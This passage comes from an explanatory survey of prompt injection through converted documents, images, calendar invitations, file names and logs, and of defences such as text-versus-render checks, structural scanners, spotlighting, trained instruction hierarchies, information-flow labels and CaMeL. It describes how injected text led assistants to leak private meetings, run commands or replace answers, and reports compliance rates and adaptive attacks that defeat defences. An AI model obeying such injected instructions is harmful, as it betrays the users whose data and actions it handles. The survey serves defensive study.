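The answers of a second model, BLIP-2, matched the false captions more often than LLaVA's did, up to 92% of the time on MMQA and 67% on WebQA. But the 92% came from a system using SigLIP, which found the right MMQA image only 15% of the time even without an attack. The results for CLIP and OpenCLIP are more informative because those search models worked well before the attack.

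The WebQA results show that a model may answer incorrectly even when correct evidence is retrieved along with the attacker's. With OpenCLIP, the two results still included a correct entry for 65% of the questions, but LLaVA answered only 6% correctly.

The last column probably overstates how often the model adopted the false claim. With SigLIP on WebQA, 24.2% of the answers matched the false caption, although the search had returned that caption for only 11.4% of the questions. Edemacu and Shokri counted a match whenever the answer appeared in the false caption, so an answer could match by coincidence even if the model had never seen the caption. The drop in correct answers is stronger evidence of harm.

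Edemacu and Shokri tried two defences. Rephrasing the user's question, in case the false caption depended on its exact wording, made little difference. On WebQA with OpenCLIP and BLIP-2, matches with the false caption fell only from 67% to 63%. Checking whether each caption resembled its image also failed, because true and false captions scored similarly. They had chosen false captions that fitted the images, and a similarity score can easily miss one wrong detail in an otherwise suitable description. They suggest comparing captions with particular parts of the image, or combining several search models and looking for disagreement, but did not test these ideas.

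The rates are weak evidence about current commercial systems because the two answering models were small and dated from 2023, and the attacker prepared a caption for each exact question. But even a more capable model might not correct a false caption that the picture could not disprove, such as one that gives the wrong date for a photograph or the wrong name for the person in it.

### A source field that carries instructions

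An attacker can also put an instruction in a descriptive field. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) built an agent that tracked electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation. A separate language model explained the agent's decisions to a human operator. Each demand reading had a source field that labelled the system it came from, and the application included this label in the explanation model's prompt.

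In the test, published in September 2026, the attacker controlled only the source field. Text in that field influenced explanation models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reveal information from earlier in their prompts. Other kinds of instruction worked on only some of the models.

Raval and colleagues call this their weakest evidence. They do not report usable trial counts, their table and figure disagree on some results, and they did not test the fixes they propose. The experiment shows that a source field can be used for injection, but it does not support ranking the three models. It also shows a problem with relying on source labels for security, because a label supplied by an outsider is only that outsider's claim about where the data came from.

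### Calendar invitations, file names and log entries

Researchers have found the same weakness in released products. In August 2025, a team that included researchers from SafeBreach Labs showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that an outsider could influence Google's Gemini assistant through an email, a calendar event or a shared document that it read for the user. The attacker needed to know the user's email address, and the user had to make an everyday request, such as asking Gemini to read their emails.

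*Invitation Is All You Need* (Doyle, 2025) describes attacks in which the instructions were in event titles and email subject lines. These attacks could expose private data or control devices in the user's home. Anyone who can send an invitation can write an event title, although it appears to be a label for a meeting.

Another security company, Miggo, found a related problem in the description field of calendar invitations. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that Gemini read event titles, descriptions, attendees and times to answer questions about a user's schedule. According to Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026), when a user asked such a question, an instruction in an invitation could make Gemini summarise private meetings and leak the summary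 by putting it in a new event. Google has since mitigated the problem.

File names have caused similar problems in programming tools. Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, had an AI chat feature that did not separate file and folder names from the system's instructions. The Eclipse Foundation's *Indirect Prompt Injection via Adversarial Workspace File and Directory Names* states that a malicious project could use these names to influence the assistant. Combined with other chat features, this could allow data to be stolen or unwanted commands to be run on the developer's computer. The Eclipse Foundation treated this as a vulnerability affecting all versions before 1.71.0.

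Microsoft responded differently to a similar report about GitHub Copilot Chat. In 2025 the security company Tenable found that Copilot could follow an instruction in a file name, although the attack did not always work and some actions required the user's approval. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that Microsoft decided in October that this was not a security vulnerability, because Workspace Trust already covered it. This feature asks users whether they trust the people who wrote the files in a folder. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that the makers of Windsurf, another AI code editor, also pointed to Workspace Trust as a partial protection.

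Workspace Trust can help if it limits what the assistant can do in an untrusted folder. In Theia, some of the chat features that made the attack possible were available even in untrusted workspaces. Workspace Trust also requires users to judge a whole project before they have read it. A developer might trust a project enough to open it and ask what it does, but not enough to let an assistant follow instructions in its file names.

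Outsiders can also supply text through log entries, because servers often record details of the requests they receive. Tenable found that an attacker could send a company a request containing an instruction, which the company's Google Cloud service would record. If an employee later asked Gemini Cloud Assist about the logs, the assistant could follow the instruction. Tenable says the instruction was easy to miss because it was in details that the employee had to open separately. SecurityWeek reports that Google patched the problem.

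These findings all come from security research, so they show that the products were vulnerable but not that criminals used the attacks. A common cause is that the application took text from someone with no authority to instruct the assistant and presented it as routine information about an event, a file or a request.

### When ordinary software trusts text from an image

The danger can also arise after the model has produced its output. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, May 2025) describes a browser extension that produced alternative text for images. When the user asked for a description, the extension sent the image to an outside service, which could also read any words in it. The extension then inserted the service's answer into the web page as HTML instead of plain text.

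If a picture contained visible program code, the service could copy the code accurately into its description, and the extension could cause the browser to run it. This is cross-site scripting, an attack in which someone else's code runs inside a page the user is visiting. The attack did not require the image model to follow an instruction or make a mistake. A more accurate description could make the attack more reliable, because the copied code would have fewer errors.

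A filter that looks for instructions to an AI might miss this attack, because the text is meant for a browser. Web developers normally prevent such attacks by inserting outside text in a form that the browser can display but not run. The extension's developer apparently did not do this with the description, perhaps because it came from a service the developer had chosen. But the description could contain words chosen by whoever made the picture.

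Carlini and colleagues found the flaw by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet the source code of 200 Chrome extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model reported 54 possible vulnerabilities of various kinds, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand. They wrote to the developers, one of whom responded with a patch, but the paper does not identify the patched extension.

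## Checking converted text against what a person sees

Many of the attacks described so far work because the model receives something that a person does not see. Removing that difference would stop these attacks without anyone having to recognise an instruction. Liu and Ming argue that applications should make sure the converted text matches the page, and that current systems do not do this.

An application can attempt this in four ways. It can ignore the text stored in the file and read only the rendered page. It can extract the stored text and compare it with the rendered page. It can scan the file's structure for suspicious constructions before extracting any text. Or it can normalise the file by converting it to one standard form that is less likely to be read in two different ways. The table shows how each method handles the four families of PDF mismatch and an attack visible on the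 page.

| Method | Replaced text | Hidden text | Changed reading order | Font decoding | Attack in plain view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only the rendered page | Yes | Yes, apart from faint text that software can read and people miss | Usually | Yes | No |
| Comparing text with page | Yes | Yes, with the same exception | Only if the comparison keeps the order of the words | Usually | No |
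| Scanning the structure | Known constructions | Known constructions | Poorly, because ordinary columns look the same | Yes, with many false alarms on academic papers | No |
| Normalising | Only if its rules cover the replacement | The kinds its rules cover | Only if it works out the layout | Seldom, because there is nothing to remove | No |

### Reading only the rendered page

An application can draw each page as an image, then run OCR on the image or give it to a vision-language model. The text stored in the file never reaches the main model, so a false lookup table or a transparent paragraph has no effect. Liu and Ming call this the strongest defence against split-view PDFs, if the application uses it consistently.

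Gemini 3's web chat apparently did not. Liu and Ming put harmless filler pages before the manipulated page in their test documents. None of the 25 mismatches worked at 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages. These were all the replaced-text and hidden-text mismatches, one of the three changes in reading order and six of the eight font-decoding mismatches. Fewer mismatches worked through Gemini's API with one-page documents.

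The service gave the user no sign that it had changed how it read the file. Liu and Ming suggest that it probably made the change to limit cost, since each additional page has to be drawn as an image and read. The attacker chooses the document's length, so they can easily avoid a protection that stops somewhere between 80 and 120 pages.

Reading images can also make answers less accurate. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on the same 191 documents as text and as page images. On the original questions, the models' scores with images were 93% to 102% of their scores with text. On questions that required two separate passages, Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 59 out of 100 with text to 37 with images, and GPT-5-nano's fell from 87 to 77. The other four models lost little or nothing, so a developer would have to measure the loss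 for the model in use.

Programs can also draw the same file differently. Li gives the example of a Word document that contains the sentence "the contract is valid" and a floating text box with the word "not". One program may place the box inside the sentence and another may place it elsewhere, so two people could read opposite statements in the same file. If an application draws the page with only one program, the result may differ from what the user sees.

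### Comparing the text with the page

A comparison keeps the extracted text, which is compact and easy to search, and uses the rendered page to check it. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that does this for hidden prompts in PDFs and web pages. It works in five steps:

1. It extracts each block of text and looks for passages similar in meaning to ten phrases typical of hidden prompts.
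2. If it finds one, it draws the smallest area of the page that contains the block.
3. It runs OCR on that area.
4. It lists the words that are in the block but not in the OCR output.
5. It raises an alarm if those words overlap with the suspicious passage.

The small area matters because the same words might appear visibly elsewhere on the page. Murray's paper, for example, quotes many prompts in ordinary type, so a hidden copy of one could pass as visible if the converted text were compared with the whole page.

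The tool works without information about how someone hid the text. It found the prompt in all 26 documents that Murray built to try out different hiding methods, including misleading fonts. It also found the prompt in all 113 real documents that contained a hidden one, mostly CVs and research papers, and did not flag six documents with visible prompts. But Murray found many of these documents by searching the web for typical prompt phrases, some of which are also on the tool's list. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the tool would find prompts with unusual wording.

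To measure false alarms, Murray ran PhantomLint on the 3,257 papers available from the machine learning conference ICML 2025. It flagged three (0.092%), all because OCR failed on non-English letters or very small type. The organisers had reported finding hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. Authors may have removed them from the final versions, or the tool may have missed them. Murray does not say which.

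PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, even though it runs OCR only on blocks that resemble a prompt. A false account number does not resemble a prompt, so the tool would never compare it with the page and would miss it.

Checking every block would remove that limit but not two others. If *T* is the set of words in the extracted text and *O* the set of words that OCR finds, PhantomLint looks for

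*T* \ *O*,

the words in *T* that are missing from *O*. This detects additions but not omissions, which would require the reverse comparison, *O* \ *T*. Neither comparison detects a change in order. For the museum notice, both would be empty.

Comparing the order of text can cause false alarms, because programs often save columns, tables and slides in an order that differs from the layout. Li's checker for Office files ignores changes in the order of whole lines to avoid flagging harmless slides, so it also misses some of the slides in which Li deliberately reversed the meaning by reordering the text.

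Comparing the outputs of several extractors would avoid the need for OCR, but it does not reliably show what a person sees. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a team that includes Liu and Ming, identifies 21 ways for an Office file to give an extractor something that Microsoft Office does not show. In one, a spreadsheet cell contains both a formula and a stored result. Excel recalculates the formula and shows 57,299, while an extractor that cannot calculate returns the stored 92,874. Fourteen of the 21 affected at least two thirds of the extractors that could read the format, so most extractors may agree on the wrong text.

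### Scanning the file's structure

A structural scanner examines how a file is built without rendering it. Liu and Ming wrote one that looks for constructions that can make the extracted text differ from the visible page, such as replacement text, switched-off layers and fonts with missing letter information. It does not analyze what the words mean, so it can flag a hidden price as easily as a hidden command.

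The scanner flagged all 25 of Liu and Ming's own test files. This shows only that the rules work as intended, because the researchers wrote each rule for one of those files. The scanner flagged five of seven samples from someone else's toolkit. The other two used document metadata and invisible characters, which the scanner does not cover.

Its main advantage is speed. On 4,722 academic papers, the scanner averaged under 0.3 seconds per file, while drawing the pages and running OCR averaged over 20 seconds on the same computer. For 10,000 similar files, one after another, the times would be:

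- structural scan: 10,000 × 0.3 seconds = 3,000 seconds, or about 50 minutes
- rendering with OCR: 10,000 × 20 seconds = 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours

The measured averages were under 0.3 seconds and over 20 seconds, so the real difference would be somewhat larger. Several computers could share the work, but the total computation would stay the same.

Many harmless files also contain the constructions the scanner looks for. Liu and Ming ran it on the academic papers and on 5,000 ordinary PDFs from the web, and report how many files each group of rules flagged:

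| Family | Web PDFs flagged | Academic papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The high figure for fonts in academic papers comes mostly from LaTeX, the typesetting system many scientists use, which often produces fonts without a lookup table. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of the font alarms by hand and found no attacks. The same scanner could therefore produce very different results depending on who sends a company its documents.

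### How many alarms would be real

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones when attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives 10,000 PDFs and uses only the hidden-text rules:

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Files received | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Malicious files | 10 | Assumed |
| Malicious files caught | 10 | Assumed |
| Harmless files flagged | 0.48% | Measured on web PDFs |
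| False alarms | 9,990 × 0.0048 ≈ 48 | Calculated |
| All files flagged | 10 + 48 = 58 | Calculated |
| Share of flagged files that are malicious | 10 / 58 ≈ 17% | Calculated |

About five in six alarms would be false. In general, if a share *p* of all files is malicious, the scanner catches a share *s* of those, and it flags a share *f* of harmless files, then

share of alarms that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

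The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on *p*, which nobody has measured for ordinary business documents. With one malicious file in 10,000 instead of ten, only about 2% of the alarms would be real. When Liu and Ming counted only the clearest signs of hidden text, they flagged 0.28% of web PDFs. At that rate, the original example would produce 38 alarms, and 26% would be real, if the stricter rules still caught all ten attacks.

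Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to choose files for a closer check, not to block them. Rendering the 58 flagged files and running OCR on them would take about 20 minutes at 20 seconds each, so both stages would take little more than an hour instead of 56 hours. If the company used all four groups of rules, the rates in the table imply at most about 280 flagged files and an hour and a half of OCR. The second stage would not catch attacks that the scanner misses, because it checks only flagged files.

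This approach is harder to apply to Office files. Liu, Liu and colleagues wrote a detection rule for each of their 21 mismatches and ran the rules on 4,263 ordinary files, of which 748 (17.5%) matched at least one rule. Sixteen of the mismatches were absent or appeared in fewer than 2% of files of the relevant type, so an alarm for one of those could be useful. The other five, including hidden columns and alternative text, appeared in up to 16.5%. The researchers conclude that a detector for these five has to consider what the text contains and what it is for.

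### Detectors that combine structure and text

Thienpreecha and Subramanian's *CrackedPDFs*, published in July 2026, tests whether a trained detector can make that judgement for PDFs. The benchmark contains 29,322 files made from 4,983 harmless originals. It pairs injected files with harmless ones made from the same originals, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising a type of document. No original has versions in both the training files and the test files.

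The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged files that contain an injection, with recall, the share of injected files that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 2,919 test files, the results were:

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, using extracted text | 0.390 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| Structure alone, better of two models | 0.651 |
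| Structure and text combined | 0.960 |
| Word frequencies alone | 1.000, but misleading |

PromptGuard's recall was 0.252, so it missed about three quarters of the injected files. The combined detector missed two of the 973 injected files and flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones, giving a precision of 93%.

An audit found that the word-frequency model scored perfectly because it relied on fixed markers around each hidden instruction and on other phrases typical of the program that created the attacks. The program had added the markers so that the researchers could check whether the text survived extraction. A real attacker would have no reason to use these markers or phrases. Thienpreecha and Subramanian had removed the known markers from the text given to the combined detector. When they retrained that detector with randomly assigned labels, its F1 fell to 0.500, which suggests that its original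 score reflected real differences between the files.

Nearly all of the detector's 78 false alarms must have come from the harmless files that were matched with attacks. Its 95.9% accuracy on the matched pairs amounts to about 80 errors, only two of which were missed attacks. It flagged about 8% of the matched harmless files and almost none of the other harmless files. The false alarm rate in an ordinary office would depend on how closely its documents resemble the matched ones.

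The detector gave the injected file the higher score in every pair. This result does not apply to normal use, where a company receives a single file and has no harmless counterpart to compare it with. The detector also performed poorly on some hiding methods missing from its training. When an acrostic spelled out the instructions, it ranked only 42% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

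### Normalising files to one standard form

Normalisation changes the file or its text instead of accepting or rejecting it. The simplest version deletes anything a reader would not be able to see. Guo and Wei's tests on web pages showed that this works only for the kinds of hidden text that the deletion rules cover.

PDF parsers have the same problem. OpenDataLoader, an open-source parser for AI applications, has filters meant to block hidden prompts. In Liu and Ming's tests, the filters stopped three of the 11 kinds of hidden text: extremely small text, text with no height and text in switched-off layers. The parser still returned the other eight kinds. It also returned text with a false lookup table and columns in the wrong order.

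Kimi K2.6 seemed to remove most hidden paragraphs, but it often missed a few hidden characters attached to a visible code and then gave the user the longer, false code. A filter that removes whole passages can therefore miss small changes, which are enough to make an account number wrong.

General file sanitisers do not help much either. They rebuild a file without programs or other active content, but Li's misleading Office files contain none. Because these files are valid documents, their converted text still differs from what a person sees after sanitising.

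Li's own defence, Prism, tries to work out what a person would see. Word and Excel formats have published rules about which text is hidden and how each number should appear. Prism applies these rules to a file *f* in a fixed sequence:

*C(f)* = serialise(order(display(visible(atoms(*f*)))))

The converter collects every piece of text (atoms), drops what the normal view hides (visible) and formats numbers as the user sees them (display). It then puts the pieces in order and joins them into *C(f)*, the text that the model receives. For the budget spreadsheet, it returns $1,000 instead of the stored 1,000,000.

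Prism recovered the visible content of all 28 additional files that Li made to test it. Three current models gave the attacker's answer in all 84 tests with ordinary extraction and in none of the 84 with Prism. When used as a checker, Prism flagged five of 193 harmless files (2.6%), though some of those five did contain text that a person would not see.

Applying the rules takes about half a millisecond per file. The rules do not determine where every text box appears, so when a position is unclear, Prism draws the file with two programs, has a vision-language model read both images and reports any disagreement. This check takes about 12 seconds. About 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and 99% of presentations contain text that needs it, which implies an average of roughly half a second, 2.5 seconds and 12 seconds per file respectively. The rules can also miss extremely small text,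 and Li has not tested whether the image check would catch it.

Any normaliser can delete important text, such as a footnote that limits a promise. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way to trace such changes. Before a language model helps to assess a grant application, the system records a hash of the original file (a short code that changes if the file does). It then keeps only the visible text and section structure, removes control characters, logs anything suspicious and records a second hash for the cleaned version.

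If an applicant appeals, an auditor can use the hashes to check which file the agency received and which text the model read. The hashes do not prove that the file and the text have the same meaning, so the auditor would still have to compare them. Bicakci gives no test results and accepts that no set of cleaning rules can cover every way of hiding text.

### When the attack is in plain view

The main objection to all these methods is that the page and the converted text can match and still be harmful. Even a perfect comparison won't flag an invoice that openly shows a thief's account number, or a malicious instruction printed in ordinary black type.

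Visible instructions are less effective when the model reads them from an image, but the protection is uneven. Liu, Xu and colleagues placed commands in their documents and told the models to treat the documents as untrusted. Some commands asked for an extra line after the answer, while others asked the model to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The table shows how often the models complied:

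| Model | Extra line: text → image | Replaced answer: text → image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0% | 0.9% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 0.2% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 3.6% → 0% |

Qwen still replaced its answer in 78% of tests, so a developer who tested it only with the extra line would wrongly conclude that using images had almost solved the problem. Haiku resisted nearly all the commands in either form, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the use of images.

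The protection also depended on how the application rendered the pages. Larger type or a higher resolution raised Qwen's rate of replaced answers by more than 25 percentage points. Coarser images were safer but led to worse answers on clean documents. In the tests of added lines and changed formats, letting the attacker try several versions of a command removed most of the advantage of images for Qwen and Gemini, but not for GPT-5-nano. These were small models, and the largest ones may behave differently.

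The models had often read the commands they did not follow, since they could copy them out when asked. Qwen followed commands far more often when it received an OCR transcript of the pages than when it received the pages themselves. Rendering a page and then running OCR on it removes hidden text, but it also turns visible instructions back into text, which Qwen was more likely to follow.

OCR is also a converter and makes its own errors. Song and Shmatikov showed that small changes to an image can make OCR return a word with the opposite meaning. OCR can also read text that people cannot. Murray found that Tesseract recognised almost-white letters on a white page, so a comparison with its output would treat that hidden text as visible. PhantomLint therefore blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR. An application that checks extracted text against OCR is comparing the output of two programs,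 and both may differ from what a person sees.

When a false account number is visible on the invoice, the main benefit of these methods is that the clerk sees the same number the model receives. The clerk can then notice the fraud, but only by checking the number against a source other than the invoice, such as the company's own record of the supplier's bank details.

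## Marking converted text and tracking its origin

The application can record where converted text came from. This matters when a false account number appears both on the page and in the converted text, because comparing the two will not expose it. In the invoice example, all the converted text came from the supplier, whether or not the clerk could see it. The application can mark the text in the prompt as the supplier's. It can also keep the record of origin outside the model, where ordinary program code uses it to decide what the assistant may do with the text.

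### Marks inside the prompt

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to mark outside text. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text. Datamarking puts a special character between its words, so "Total due 400 pounds" becomes "Total^due^400^pounds". Encoding rewrites the whole text in a code such as base64, which the model has to decode. In each case, the developer's instructions explain the mark and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

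The researchers tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an injected instruction to reply with a single keyword. In a summary task with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack success rate was around 60% without these defenses. Delimiters cut it by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. In a question-answering task, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks because the model made mistakes decoding the text, while GPT-4 could mostly handle encoded text.

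Hines and colleagues advised against plain delimiters, because an attacker who learns the symbols can include them in a document and appear to end the marked passage. A marker chosen at random for each request is harder to forge. There are *N*ᵏ possible markers of *k* characters from a set of *N*, so five characters from a set of 20 give 3.2 million. Even if the marker isn't forged, the model can still follow an instruction that it has correctly identified as outside text.

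The researchers compare the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as voices. Moving the tones to other frequencies stopped conversations from accidentally interfering with them, but people could still make free calls by imitating the tones. Telephone companies later moved the control signals to a separate channel. Spotlighting resembles the change of frequency, and common language models have no separate channel. ASIDE's rotated embeddings are one attempt to provide something like one.

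Hines and colleagues said they did not clearly understand why spotlighting worked. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which reports Google's tests on its own model, suggests that the marks helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, which made the model less likely to recognise it as an instruction. If so, an attacker might find wording that the model still recognises despite the marks.

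### Training a model to rank its sources

A developer can also train the model to give some sources more authority than others. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, for example, ranks the developer's instructions above the user's and both above text from tools. Two other published methods, StruQ and SecAlign, use a simpler division between instructions and data. Pandya and colleagues explain that both methods separate the two with special tokens and delete those tokens from incoming data so that an outsider cannot supply them.

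StruQ trains the model on examples in which it follows the user's instruction and ignores another one in the data. SecAlign trains it to prefer answers that follow the trusted instruction over those that follow the injected one. Both methods reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to nearly zero. An established automated attack still worked against StruQ about 60% of the time but almost never against SecAlign. Pandya and colleagues later developed a stronger attack that succeeded against SecAlign more often.

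### When the attacker knows about the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and most of the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Four of the 12 try to make the model separate instructions from data:

| Defence | Fixed or handwritten attacks | Adaptive attacks |
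|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Near 0% | 100% of cases tested |
| Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

Filters did little better. Three of the four that the researchers tested, including PromptGuard, let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. In an online competition that the team ran, over 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all.

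Some successful attacks presented the harmful action as a step the user's task required. Marking the converted text does little against this, because the model has to use that text to do the task.

The attackers in these tests had a lot of computing power and could retry after each failure, so the rates do not predict what an ordinary criminal would achieve. Nasr and colleagues also warn against using them to compare the defences, because the tests differed. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. However, the results show that low rates on a fixed set of attacks are poor evidence of security. This also applies to the untrusted-data markers that Chen and colleagues tried on text in images.

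Newer models resist fixed attacks much better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 combinations of user task and injected instruction on each of five models in October 2026. With no protection outside the model, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of tests on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the zero may reflect the attacks in their benchmark, and Chen and colleagues' adaptive images did work on GPT-5.5.

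### A label the model cannot change

Information-flow control, a long-established method in computer security, gives each piece of data a label recording its origin. Ordinary program code stores and updates the labels, and checks them against a rule before the assistant uses a tool. The check does not depend on the model's judgement, and an injected instruction that influences what the model writes still cannot edit the labels.

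Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two basic levels of trust, *T* for trusted and *U* for untrusted. If a program or model produces a value *y* from inputs *x*₁ to *xₙ*, the label of *y* is

ℓ(*y*) = ℓ(*x*₁) ⊔ ℓ(*x*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*xₙ*)

The symbol ⊔, called a join, selects the least trusted label, so a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is. For example, *T* ⊔ *T* = *T*, but *T* ⊔ *U* = *U*.

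Labels can also list who is allowed to read a text. If Ana and Ben are allowed to read one document and Ben and Carla another, only Ben is allowed to read a summary of both. A label that tracks trust instead lists everyone who could have influenced the text. If Ana and Ben could have written the first document and Ben and Carla the second, the summary's label lists all three.

In the invoice example, the labels would develop like this:

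| Value | Produced from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request | The clerk's typing | *T* |
| Converted text | The supplier's PDF | *U* |
| Account number for the payment | The request and the converted text | *T* ⊔ *U* = *U* |
| Account number on file | The company's supplier list | *T* |

A rule that forbids payments to any untrusted account number would stop the fraud, but it would also stop every genuine invoice. The company can instead allow the payment if the number matches its supplier list. For an account number *a* and the set *S* of accounts on the list, the rule is

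allow payment to *a* only if ℓ(*a*) = *T* or *a* ∈ *S*

A thief's number is not on the list, so the payment stops whether the number was hidden in the text layer, altered in the image or printed openly on the page.

The match checks only the account, but the amount also came from the PDF, so a genuine supplier could still overcharge unless another rule compares the amount with an order or a limit. The company also has to protect the supplier list. If the assistant could update the list from an email announcing new bank details, an attacker could change the list first and then send the invoice.

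### What a converter would have to record

Costa and colleagues attach labels to structured data, in which each value has its own field. A label on a field also covers everything inside it, so an email's subject and body can have different labels from its sender. Converted text could use the same arrangement if the converter recorded enough about each passage:

| Information | Invoice | Voice request |
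|---|---|---|
| Source | PDF attached to a supplier's email | The device's microphone |
| Conversion step | Parser or OCR engine, with its version | Transcriber, with its version |
| Position | Page and area of the page | Time and speaker |
| Whether a person could perceive it | Whether the words appear on the drawn page | Whether the voice was clear or faint |

If the converter returns only a plain string, most of this information is lost. The application still knows which file it sent for conversion, so it can mark the whole string as untrusted, which is enough for the payment rule. But it can't tell a visible total from a hidden one, and if a transcript includes both the user and someone on television, it has to trust both speakers or neither.

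The application has to assign the source label itself rather than copy it from the file, because an outsider can write anything in a source field, as Raval and colleagues' electricity experiment showed. A correct source label would not expose a tampered transcriber, but a record of the conversion step would let an investigator find every transcript the tampered version produced.

The best-known tests of provenance labels avoid most of these difficulties. They use the AgentDojo benchmark, where simulated tools return structured data and no converter has to interpret a PDF or recording. Costa and colleagues also labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. A company would not know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it would have to label more fields as untrusted or risk missing one that attackers use.

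### CaMeL: planning before reading

In April 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, builds on this design and fixes a weakness in it (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

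The weakness is that injected text can still change the values the plan uses. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document. But the quarantined model has to read the notes, and an instruction in them could make it return the attacker's address. The assistant would then follow the original plan but send the document to the attacker.

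CaMeL therefore labels every value. For the invoice, it would work as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the clerk's request and writes a short program to read the file, extract the payment details and make the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the converted text without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model extracts the account number and amount in a fixed format.
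4. The interpreter records that both values came from the PDF, and who may read them.
5. Before the payment, a policy written in code examines these records and allows or refuses the call.

The privileged model finishes the program before anyone opens the PDF, so text in the PDF cannot add a step. Researchers call this control-flow integrity. The policies deal with the remaining danger, a false value in a legitimate step. If the quarantined model is a small one running on the user's own computer, the split also protects privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model never sees the document.

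Willison welcomed CaMeL because it did not rely on another AI model to recognise attacks. An attacker can still look for the 1% of attacks that a 99% effective detector misses. CaMeL's developers reported that it effectively solved AgentDojo but did not fully solve prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain its policies, and the system may have to ask users for approval.

### The price of planning blind

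The privileged model has to write a program for data it has never seen, so developers must describe the format of each tool's output in advance. This is easy for a list of bank transactions, but an invoice can have any layout, so the program has to leave more of the work to the quarantined model.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested how CaMeL affects performance on 112 professional tasks that a main agent divides among four specialised ones. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Stronger models seem to handle the restrictions better, but the loss is still large for a business that depends on the assistant.

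Small models may be unable to use CaMeL at all. *CapLite* (2026), which proposes a defence for such models, describes a harmless task on which Qwen3-1.7B with CaMeL made 30 model calls and never used a tool. Another small model failed to return a program. In a banking case with an injected payment, CaMeL did not pay the attacker but gave the user an empty answer. These are single cases, so they don't show how common such failures are.

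Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check before the program runs. CaMeL normally discovers a forbidden step only when it reaches it, after earlier steps have used time and money. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of every path it could take and checks the rules on all of them. One of its rules concerns payments:

**AG**(*call_send_money* ⇒ ¬(*recipient_tainted* ∨ *amount_tainted*))

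**AG** means "at every point on every path". The rule forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount depends on untrusted data. An invoice assistant could satisfy it only by taking both values from the company's own records. When a program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT gives the privileged model an example of the forbidden path and asks for a repaired program. CaMeLoT treats loops cautiously, so it can reject some safe programs.

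### FIDES: hiding only what would lower trust

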